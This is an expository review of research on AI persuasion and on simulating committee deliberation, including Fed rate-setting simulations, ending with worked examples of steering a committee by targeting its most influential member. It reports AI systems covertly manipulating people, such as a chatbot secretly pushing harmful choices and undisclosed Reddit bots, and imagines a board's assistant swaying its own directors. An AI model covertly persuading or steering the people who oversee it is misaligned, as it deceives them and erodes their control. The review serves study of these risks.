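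In the first version of the game, the target was a simple program that always chose the proposal that best matched its preferences, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and liked, and in the other the persuader had to ask. Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)^*n*, and the chance of then including both useful ones is 1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*. The chance of doing both is the product of these, which peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6.

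OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, won 78% of games when it could see what the target knew and liked. Without that information, it did not do significantly better than chance. Human players won 22% of games with the information and 29% without it.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and then replaced the program playing the target with people. In the second experiment, these people were assigned likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched them. In the third, the people playing the target kept their own preferences, which the researchers had recorded in a survey beforehand. The table gives the share of games that each persuader won.

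| Target | Persuader | Knowledge and values shown | Knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Program | Humans | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 54% | 37% |

o3 nearly always lost when it played against the program and had to find things out for itself. It asked fewer questions than the human players (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Moore and colleagues suggest that people think of beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour that they can try to change, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. They also accept that o3 may have planned badly over several turns, lost track of what it had learned,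 or coped poorly with such an unhelpful partner.

### Why people were easier to persuade than a program

With people as targets, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when it was shown the target's knowledge and values. When this information was hidden and the values were assigned, o3 won half its games and asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game.

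To find out why, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen given the facts each human target heard. In the games with assigned values and hidden information, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whoever the persuader was. In 19% of games with assigned values, the human targets chose a proposal that suited those values better than the program's choice would have, and they almost never chose a worse one, so mistakes alone don't explain the difference. People told the persuader what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept to its first choice, whereas people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. In the third experiment, a persuader could also try to change what the target valued, and o3 argued in one game that tight safety controls often hide problems.

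The experiments with people were small, and the 94% comes from 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of the 422 in the third because the target's opening choice did not match the assigned or recorded values. When they relaxed this rule for the third experiment, o3's gain from seeing the target's knowledge and values was no longer significant, but its lead over human persuaders who could also see them was still significant.

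These results could mean that persuasion can succeed without a model of the target. A fluent assistant might win approval for the acquisition without seeing the minutes, so a rule withholding them would not remove the danger.

The other reading is that a model supplied from outside can help a persuader a great deal. Moore and colleagues divide persuasion into finding out what the target knows and wants, and calculating which facts will change the target's choice. o3 was much better than people at the calculation. Its success rate against the program rose from 6% to 65% when it was given what the target knew and wanted, and three years of board minutes could give the board's assistant similar help. However, the information in the game was exact, unlike a digital twin's. The benefit was also less certain against people. With assigned values, the rise from 51% to 66% could have been chance.

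Moore and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people may still out-persuade a model like o3 when the target examines each argument carefully, because arguments tailored to the individual should work best then. Directors who take their duties seriously would examine arguments this way. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and much stronger models have followed, so its failure to ask questions is weak evidence of what current models do.

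A language model may register more about a listener than the model's behaviour reveals. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained simple classifiers called probes on the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3b, as it processed other people's conversations. From about 100 examples of each kind, the probes learned to estimate the listener's personality and whether the persuasion was working. They sometimes misclassified conversations, for example by treating a polite goodbye after a refusal as a sign of success. The model only read the conversations, so the experiment does not show that a persuading model would use such information.

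### Trials with and without personal data

Trials of personalisation compare persuaders who are given facts about the listener with persuaders who are not. An early trial suggested that these facts help a great deal. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 Americans debate questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. In some debates, one side also received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to tailor its arguments.

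When GPT-4 had the personal data, people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated another human. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 would have a chance of about 65%. Without the data, the odds were 21.3% higher, equivalent to a chance of about 55%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Human debaters did not benefit from the data.

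Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so neither directly measures what the personal data added. Dividing one by the other suggests that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about half. But the 81.7% figure has a wide confidence interval, from 26% to 161%, so the data's true effect could be much smaller.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial that found a much smaller benefit. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

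The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: giving the model the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it, training models on conversations paired with this information and nine more facts about each person, and using all of this information to select replies. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect. None added more than 1 point in any of the studies, while other changes to the persuader added much more.

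| Change to the persuader | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Automatic selection of the most promising reply, in open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The automatic selection is a form of the search over a fitted model described earlier. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, a second model predicted how far each would shift the person's view, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The second model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations with other people. Knowledge of how people in general respond to an argument therefore increased persuasion several times as much as facts about the individual did. Automatic selection produced a smaller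 gain, about 0.6 points, in models that their developers had already trained extensively.

Two of the instructions drew most heavily on the listener: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Models told to use either were also less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Later results are mixed but mostly closer to those of the large trial. Argyle (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and did not find that tailoring a message or letting people discuss it with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans when appealing for donations, across levels of personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that messages tailored to personality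 or values can beat generic ones, but that other large studies find tailoring has little advantage over a strong generic prompt.

A persuader can often learn facts about a person without asking. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without revealing they were AI. They tailored their replies to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, inferred from that user's earlier posts.

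### Winning with more facts

If personal data adds so little, something else must explain why language models persuade so well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were told to persuade by providing information.

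The models shifted views on British policy by about 13 points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. Ordinary people shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Many returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, these debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

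The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it match their length and speed. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them inaccurate information.

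Human persuaders gained no comparable advantage from paying attention to the listener. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones where persuaders relied mainly on facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. If the third is correct, making many claims can substitute for a model of the listener, and a persuader who already knew the right argument would not need the other 36 claims. Knowing that argument would be most useful where space is short, as in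 a two-page board paper.

Results on conspiracy beliefs suggest that volume is not always needed to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told an AI to keep its replies as short as possible while remaining persuasive. It wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, and its effect was not detectably weaker. But it still made nearly 18 claims per conversation, more than the slowed-down AI did in the other study.

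### Covert and open persuasion

Participants in most of these trials had agreed to a conversation on a set topic, but someone who secretly controls a chatbot must wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

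Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation.

The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot could argue only when a user happened to mention it, so the comparison does not show that hiding the aim made the arguments weaker. Experiments that hold the topic constant and vary only what people know about the aim have had mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used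 GPT-5.6-terra on British policy questions, found that disclosure did reduce persuasion. Its disclosure gave people more information than the one in *Just the Facts*, including the chatbot's instructions word for word.

Covert influence can be strong when people ask an AI for advice on the decision it has been instructed to influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, and four ways to respond, one of them clearly best. Each person discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. When GPT-4o was secretly instructed to promote a harmful option, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of the emotional problems, compared with 12.8% for a neutral version. The effect was also large for purchases. Adding a list of established psychological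 tactics to the hidden instruction did not make GPT-4o more effective.

All the versions, including the neutral one, were given the participant's personality traits, so the trial cannot show how much these helped. The participants also had nothing to lose and no settled opinion to defend, unlike those in the eight-week experiment. But a director with a board paper is closer to Sabour and colleagues' participants in one respect, because the director has to read about the acquisition and the assistant does not have to wait for someone to bring it up.

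### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that results from paid participants carry over to ordinary life. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to a persuader better than the best humans, yet there is no evidence of its effects in the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that the models can change minds but expects turning that ability into real influence to be harder.

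AI models can clearly persuade people, but it is less certain how many people they would reach. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person must first receive a message and then accept it. If a conversation moves opinion by 21 points but only one person in twenty would ever have it, the average change across the population is about 1 point.

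Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their contest between AI and experts, since few people outside a paid survey would spend 14 minutes in a text argument. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

These objections are strong against fears of mass persuasion but weaker for a committee, such as a company board. Directors read board papers as part of their job and vote within days, and an acquisition they approve will have gone through even if they later change their minds. Large-scale persuasion of voters would probably show up in polls or election results, but outsiders might find no evidence that a paper had tipped one board vote.

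The sceptics' other objection, that personal data adds little, applies to committees as much as to voters. A common reply is that the trials used crude profiles. Age, income and party reveal little about how someone weighs an argument, and even the personality traits that some trials used are far less detailed than three years of a director's comments on earlier proposals. In MindGames, by contrast, the persuader saw exactly which facts the target lacked and what the target wanted, which helped o3 a great deal against the program.

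This reply is only partly right. In their 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models each person's own explanation of their opinion as well as demographics, and still gained less than a point. But the models could pick up much of the same information during the conversation, so a profile supplied in advance may have added little. The writer of a board paper gets no replies to learn from, and may gain more from knowing the reader beforehand. One written explanation also doesn't record how a person has reacted to many different arguments.

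*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues more generally that a persuader who can personalise has every option a generic persuader has, plus others. It therefore suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best and how much it can increase the persuasive effect.

Suppose the assistant can send each director one of two covering notes. The first raises the chance of a yes vote by 10 points for five directors and by 2 points for the other four, and the second does the reverse. Sending everyone the first note raises the chance by an average of 6.4 points, while sending each director the more effective note raises it by 10. Knowing which note works better on each director therefore adds 3.6 points, but it would add nothing if the same note worked best on everyone.

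Imperfect knowledge of the directors can make the assistant less persuasive than no knowledge at all. If it picks the right note for each director with probability *q*, its average gain is 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) points. That exceeds the 6.4 points it would gain by sending everyone the first note only when *q* is above 5/9, or about 56%. At 80%, the gain would be 8.4 points. Pohl and colleagues asked six language models to rank arguments for particular people, and the models did about as well as chance. With a model like that, the assistant would choose the right note half the time and gain 6 points, slightly less than if it sent everyone the first note.

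## How a committee's deliberation is modelled

Predicting one person requires knowing how that person responds to a message, but with a committee it also matters how the members respond to each other. A director may enter the room opposed to an acquisition and leave in favour of it because of something the chair said.

### Why a system might need such a model

Critch and Krueger had helpful uses in mind for a model of a committee's deliberation. They compare the AI system to a good chief executive, who considers what each shareholder wants, how much each has invested and how their opinions will change once they meet and talk. The system could fill gaps in its instructions by imagining a longer meeting. It might also need to foresee what happens if a member considers leaving to build a rival system. It should also be as cautious as the committee would want it to be after examining its work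 closely. Critch and Krueger suggest that this may be easier than modelling deliberation in general, because it covers only how the group accepts and rejects risks. If the committee appoints a spokesperson, the system still needs a model of the committee, because the spokesperson's requests depend on it.

Critch and Krueger (2020) describe a method with three steps. The designer assumes that the committee's members behave like an existing model of interacting agents, fits the model's parameters to the committee's observed behaviour, and uses the fitted model to predict what the committee will do or think. If the members have similar goals, the designer can start from a model of teamwork. If they don't, a model of negotiation suits them better. Critch and Krueger found little formal work on spoken negotiation between more than two parties, but language models have since made it possible to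 simulate members who argue in prose. An older model that uses only numbers shows more clearly what a designer has to fit.

### A panel of three

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that people in a group revise their opinions by averaging. In each round, every member takes a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own. If *x*(*t*) is the list of opinions after *t* rounds and *W* is the table of weights, then

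*x*(*t* + 1) = *Wx*(*t*).

Suppose a committee of three members, A, B and C, must decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. Each member holds an opinion between 0 (certainly unsafe) and 1 (certainly safe), and the committee approves the product if the members settle on 0.6 or more.

| Member | Starting opinion | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
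| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

After one round, A's opinion is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.62. B moves to 0.59 and C to 0.47. After two rounds, the opinions are about 0.58, 0.58 and 0.55, and further rounds shrink the differences toward zero.

There is a shortcut to the final figure. Call the members' influence weights *a*, *b* and *c*, where an influence weight is the share of the committee's final opinion that traces back to one member's starting opinion. The three add up to 1, and the total *a* × (A's opinion) + *b* × (B's opinion) + *c* × (C's opinion) must stay the same from round to round. That requires:

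- *a* = 0.6*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.3*c*
- *b* = 0.2*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.3*c*
- *c* = 0.2*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.4*c*

Since *a* + *b* = 1 − *c*, the last line becomes *c* = 0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.4*c*, which gives *c* = 0.25. Putting *c* = 0.25 and *a* = 0.75 − *b* into the second line gives *b* = 0.25, so *a* = 0.5. When the members finally agree, their shared opinion must equal the total they started with:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.575.

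The model predicts that the panel will narrowly reject the product. Because B and C both listen to A, discussion raises support for the product above 0.5, the plain average of the starting opinions, but not enough for the panel to approve it.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that everyone keeps averaging. If C refused to move from 0.2, the same arithmetic would eventually bring A and B down to 0.2, which few real colleagues would allow. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) reviews later models that relax this assumption. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, members keep some attachment to their initial view. If each of the three gave half the weight to their starting opinion in every round and half to DeGroot's average, they would settle at about 0.70, 0.54 and 0.36 and never agree. In other models, people listen only to those whose opinions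 are already close to their own.

The outcome of a meeting is also weak evidence of who influenced it most. An observer who knew the starting opinions and the final 0.575, but not *W*, could explain the result equally well with influence weights of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, which would make B the most influential member. Those weights would give the same forecast for that meeting but a different one for the next, when the members start from other opinions. The choice of weights would also matter to anyone hoping to alter the outcome.

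### Getting the numbers from experts

Around 1980, the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built a model that forecast political decisions from specialists' estimates. For each decision, the specialists listed everyone with a stake in it and estimated what outcome each wanted, how much influence each had and how much each cared. The program used these estimates to work out who would gain by pressuring whom, adjusted the positions accordingly over several rounds, and forecast where they would end up.

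The CIA used the model in the 1980s, along with its own version, Factions. Stanley Feder, an analyst at the agency, reported that the model and the agency's conventional analysis were each right about 90% of the time, but that the model predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. Specialists supplied the model's inputs, so the comparison shows what the calculation added to their knowledge and doesn't show that a program could work without them.

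Language models can be used to get the inputs from what people have written. Berjawi and colleagues copied two networks of Twitter users, gave each simulated user traits drawn from the real user's posts, and had a small language model, Mistral-7B, update their opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, its predictions for individuals were off by 0.150 on average for posts about COVID-19 and 0.121 for posts about the 2020 US election. Both errors were less than half those of the best traditional model. However, the "opinions" were scores for how positive or negative a post sounded, and Twitter users, unlike a committee, don't have to reach a decision.

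### Simulating the committee that sets US interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. Its twelve voters are the Federal Reserve's seven governors and five presidents of its regional banks. Members give speeches, their votes are public, and full transcripts appear after five years. Few committees leave such a good record, so researchers have simulated this one repeatedly.

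*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) recreated the eight meetings of 2018 with GPT-4o mini. A simulated economist read the committee's briefing material and proposed options to raise, lower or hold the rate. Five simulated members, each with a real member's biography and a personality inferred from past speeches, formed a private view and presented it. They then debated, speaking three times each, and voted after hearing from a simulated lawyer. The simulated vote matched the real decision at six of the eight meetings. Predicting no change every time would have matched four, but the real committee alternated between holding and raising the rate all year, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have done better than the simulation.

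Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, used seven agents that did not represent real members. The agents ranged from strongly hawkish (keen to raise rates against inflation) to strongly dovish (keen to cut rates to help the economy). Each received a summary of regional business conditions, three months of inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions. The agents saw one another's predictions and reasons for up to ten rounds. If they had not agreed by then, the majority view became the forecast.

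Takano and colleagues made the test hard by choosing 60 meetings at which the decision differed from those before and after. The agents got 31 right, while always answering "hold" would have got 30. Their advantage was larger on F1, which weights rises, holds and cuts equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They scored 0.476 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for always answering "hold". They never predicted a rise when the committee cut, or a cut when it raised. Debate improved the agents' score from 0.415 to 0.476. It also made their votes more alike, increasing the share for "hold" from 56% to 70%.

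The largest simulation, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), covers 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. It gives GPT-4o the economic data available before each meeting and a profile of each voting member. The simulated members first state a preferred rate and their confidence in it. They then discuss the economy, with junior members speaking first, and only afterwards say which rate they favour. The simulated chair proposes a rate, which passes unless at least half the members dissent.

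Kazinnik and Sinclair turned each member's confidence, *c*, into an uncertainty of 0.25 × (1 − *c*)/*c* percentage points around the member's preferred rate. A member who was 50% confident had an uncertainty of 0.25 points, and one who was 80% confident had about 0.06. On hearing an argument, a member moved to a weighted average of their own position and the speaker's, and less certain members moved further. This is DeGroot's averaging again, with weights based on the members' confidence.

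The simulation predicted the direction of the decision correctly at 198 of the 218 meetings. Its predicted rate was off by 0.083 percentage points on average, against 0.126 for a forecast of no change. Resetting the simulation to the real interest rate, statement and membership before every meeting improved its accuracy. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, written for the European Central Bank about an earlier version, Holm-Hadulla (2026) noted that accuracy was much lower without this reset.

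*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used only three simulated members, each representing a type of policymaker. It correctly predicted the decisions at 15 of 16 meetings, but its inputs included the odds that financial markets gave to each decision, so much of its accuracy may have come from traders' forecasts. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built digital twins of 17 committee participants from their public statements, without simulating a meeting. They asked each twin 30 questions about monetary policy, scored the answers from dovish to hawkish and averaged the scores.

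| Simulation | Meetings tested | Decisions predicted correctly | Correct if always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 | 52% | 50% |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 | 94% | 56% |
| Helm and Dassori | 32 | 69% | 47% |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 | 91% | 66% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the meetings differ in difficulty and the systems had different information. A simple rule can also be more accurate than predicting "no change". On Helm and Dassori's 32 meetings, repeating the previous decision was right 78% of the time, more often than the twins were. That rule fails whenever the committee changes course, which is when a forecast is most useful. The twins caught two of the seven changes but predicted none of the six cuts.

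### Predicting how people will rank a statement

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a mediation system that Google DeepMind researchers and others presented in 2024. It helps a small group agree on a written statement about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Participants first write a paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, based only on what that person wrote.

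The researchers trained the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings of real drafts. The system turns the model's predictions into a ranking of the drafts for each participant and holds a simulated election. It can count the rankings by the Schulze method, under which a draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote always wins. The participants write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system then writes new drafts and holds another simulated election.

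Participants endorsed the resulting statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The system also produced its statements in seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. This is indirect evidence that the predicted rankings were useful, although a system can pick a popular draft without ranking all 32 correctly for everyone.

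The machine predicts each person's reaction to a text and adds the reactions up. It doesn't model how participants influence each other. The people deliberate when they read the winning statement and criticise it. A board's assistant could do the same with nine directors and a stack of draft papers, to predict which draft was likely to win a vote taken before any discussion.

### The discussion or only the result

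Kazinnik and Sinclair tested whether simulating the discussion improves the forecast. They applied a voting formula to the members' initial views, with no discussion. The formula predicted the right direction at 93% of meetings, against 91% for the full simulation, and its average error was slightly smaller, at 0.075 percentage points. Nearly all the accuracy therefore came from predicting what each member thought before the discussion. Helm and Dassori's results suggest that modelling every member may also be unnecessary, since a twin of the chair alone predicted decisions exactly as well as all 17 twins together.

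The simulated discussion produced agreement. Dissent rose by about 40% when Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the round on the economy or the chair's opening remarks. But the amount of dissent is weak evidence of realism, because they set the threshold for dissenting so that dissent occurred about as often as in the real committee. Comparing who dissents, and in which direction, is a better test, and the meetings held since then allow a rough comparison.

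The forecast for July 2026 was a rate of 3.583%. ABA Banking Journal's *Divided FOMC holds rates steady* (2026) reports that the committee kept its range of 3.5% to 3.75%, so the forecast was close to the midpoint of 3.625%. Beth Hammack, Lorie Logan and Neel Kashkari dissented because they wanted a rise. The simulation had placed Hammack and Logan on the hawkish side but Kashkari among the doves, and in its main scenario for 2026 he was one of the two members who dissented most often, in favour of cuts. In October, Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reported that Lisa Cook, another of the simulated doves, had dissented in favour of a rise.

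The simulation used economic data from March, and inflation worries grew over the following months, so Kashkari and Cook may have responded sensibly to news that their simulated versions never received. Even so, a forecast can be right about the committee but wrong about its members, and MiniFed shows the same pattern. The real members voted unanimously at the meetings it covered, while the simulated ones were often split. Excluding a chair who voted only once, individual simulated members matched their real counterparts at between 37.5% and 87.5% of meetings, and majority voting hid many of these errors.

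The rate committee may also be a poor case for studying the effects of discussion. Kazinnik and Sinclair quote James Bullard, a former member, who called the meetings "a snapshot of the ongoing debate", which continues all year. Members who have argued in speeches for weeks may have little left to say that could change a colleague's vote. Jurors, by contrast, are not supposed to discuss the case until they have heard the evidence, so a simulation that ignores their discussion could miss much more.

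A single number also leaves out much of what a committee decides. Holm-Hadulla points out that rate-setters argue about wording, signals about future policy and the size of each step, as well as the rate. If a majority votes on one number, the middle member's position wins. When members decide two or more questions at once, there may be no package that beats all the others, in which case the order of discussion could affect the result.

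An assistant used only to predict whether a board will approve a budget can ignore how the directors reach their decision. But Critch and Krueger's system was supposed to work out what a committee would decide in a much longer meeting, and records of normal meetings contain no examples of such meetings. If a model can predict the usual result from the members' opening positions, that is no reason to trust its forecast of what they would decide after ten more hours of argument.

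### What makes the models fail

The most basic problem is the shortage of past decisions. In DeGroot's model, a committee of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1) weights to estimate, since each member's weights must add up to 1. The panel of three has six, and a board of nine has 72. Suppose the board's minutes recorded every director's opinion as a number before and after each discussion. Each meeting would supply one equation per director, and each director has eight unknown weights, so estimating them would take at least eight meetings, even if only colleagues' opinions ever changed a director's mind. Ordinary minutes mostly record the decision and would be far less informative.

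Language models get round this by starting from general knowledge of how people argue, but the shortage still makes them hard to test. A system that is right 80% of the time has about a one in seven chance of getting at least 15 out of 16 meetings right, so the score that Hou and colleagues report can't distinguish a good forecaster from an excellent one. They acknowledge that 16 meetings is a small test. The supply of new cases is also shrinking slightly. *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture*, in The Business Times, reports that Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, plans one fewer rate-setting meeting in 2027.

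Most committees also meet behind closed doors. Transcripts make up about a third of Helm and Dassori's material, but because of the five-year delay, the twins could not use recent ones. When the researchers let the twins read each transcript as if it had been public straight after the meeting, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. A system that attends the meetings might therefore predict them better than any outsider could. This is why Critch and Krueger describe modelling a committee as opposite in spirit to giving it privacy from the AI system it oversees, and they leave open how to do both. Members can also reveal less. Financial Express' *US Fed holds rates steady as 3 policymakers dissent* reports that Warsh removed guidance about future decisions from the committee's statements, which leaves forecasters with less to read.

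When the membership changes, part of the fitted model becomes obsolete. A new member brings their own weights, and everyone else has to decide how much to listen to them. Five of the twelve votes on the rate committee changed hands between July 2025 and March 2026. In one experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a stagnating economy with persistently high inflation and replaced four of the twelve members with either well-known hawks or well-known doves. By the end of the year, the simulated rate was 1.68 percentage points higher with the hawks than with the doves. Their simulation may exaggerate the effect, but if it is even roughly right, a model fitted to last year's committee could be badly wrong about this year's.

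Newcomers are also the hardest members to model. Helm and Dassori had 9,855 excerpts from the chair's statements but only 83 from the newest regional president's, and they could not build a twin for a temporary appointee who had published nothing. Kazinnik and Sinclair had to decide how Warsh would behave as chair before he had chaired a meeting. They described him to the language model as a hawk who currently favoured cuts. An earlier version of their system had Warsh siding with the doves, and the later version had him favouring no change. The real committee under Warsh raised rates in September 2026.

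Finally, the language model may have memorised the decisions it is meant to predict. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o about past meetings without giving it any economic data, it stated the rate decision correctly for 97% of them. They argue that the simulation did not rely on this memory, because its average error was much the same for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended (0.082 points) as for the 22 after (0.091), and nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose decisions GPT-4o had stated correctly. This evidence is good but not conclusive. The simulation got the direction right at only 78% of meetings from 2023 to 2026, the lowest figure for any period. In April 2026 they also recorded forecasts of a cut at the next meeting and a rise at the one after, but the committee did neither. They say that a corrected version would have got both right, but they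 made the correction afterwards.

The smaller studies are more exposed to the risk that the model already has the answer. Helm and Dassori's twins did no better than a constant forecast of "no change" on meetings after the training data ended. Seok and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could describe what Cleveland car dealers had told the Federal Reserve in 2018, so they instructed it to forget what it knew about the meeting. Its next answers were mostly wrong, but a model told to act ignorant still has the information. In Seok and colleagues' published sample of instructions for May 2018, the profile of the chair, Jerome Powell, includes the view that interest rates should stay unchanged, which is what the committee decided.

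A private board's decisions are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, so a test on them would avoid this problem. But a board that met eight times a year and took one major decision at each meeting would provide only 24 decisions in three years. If the directors approved 20 of them, a program that always predicted approval would be right 83% of the time without modelling anyone.

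## How such a model could be used to steer a committee

Someone who wants to steer a single reader can only change what that reader sees and hears, but with a committee they may also be able to choose which member to approach, who speaks first, which options are voted on first and who receives which information. None of these choices requires a false statement, and a chair or secretary has to make most of them before any meeting.

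### Whom to persuade

In the safety panel described earlier, A has an influence weight of 0.5, while B and C have 0.25 each. The model forecasts a final opinion of 0.575, just short of the 0.6 at which the panel approves the product. Suppose the manufacturer can raise one member's starting opinion by 0.08 before the meeting. If it chooses A, the final opinion rises by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, to 0.615, and the panel approves. If it chooses B or C, the final opinion rises by only 0.02, to 0.595, and the panel refuses.

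The best target is the member with the highest product of influence weight and change of opinion, who is not always the most influential member. If the effort that moves A by 0.04 would move B by 0.1, the manufacturer would do better to talk to B. On the imaginary board, winning over the former regulator could bring three of the five votes that management needs, because the two newer directors follow her.

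The manufacturer has to know the influence weights, the starting opinions and how far its approach will move each member. An error in the weights can lead it to approach the wrong member. A manufacturer who believed the alternative weights mentioned earlier (0.4, 0.45 and 0.15) would approach B, expecting a final opinion of 0.611. With the true weights, the final opinion would be 0.595 and the committee would refuse.

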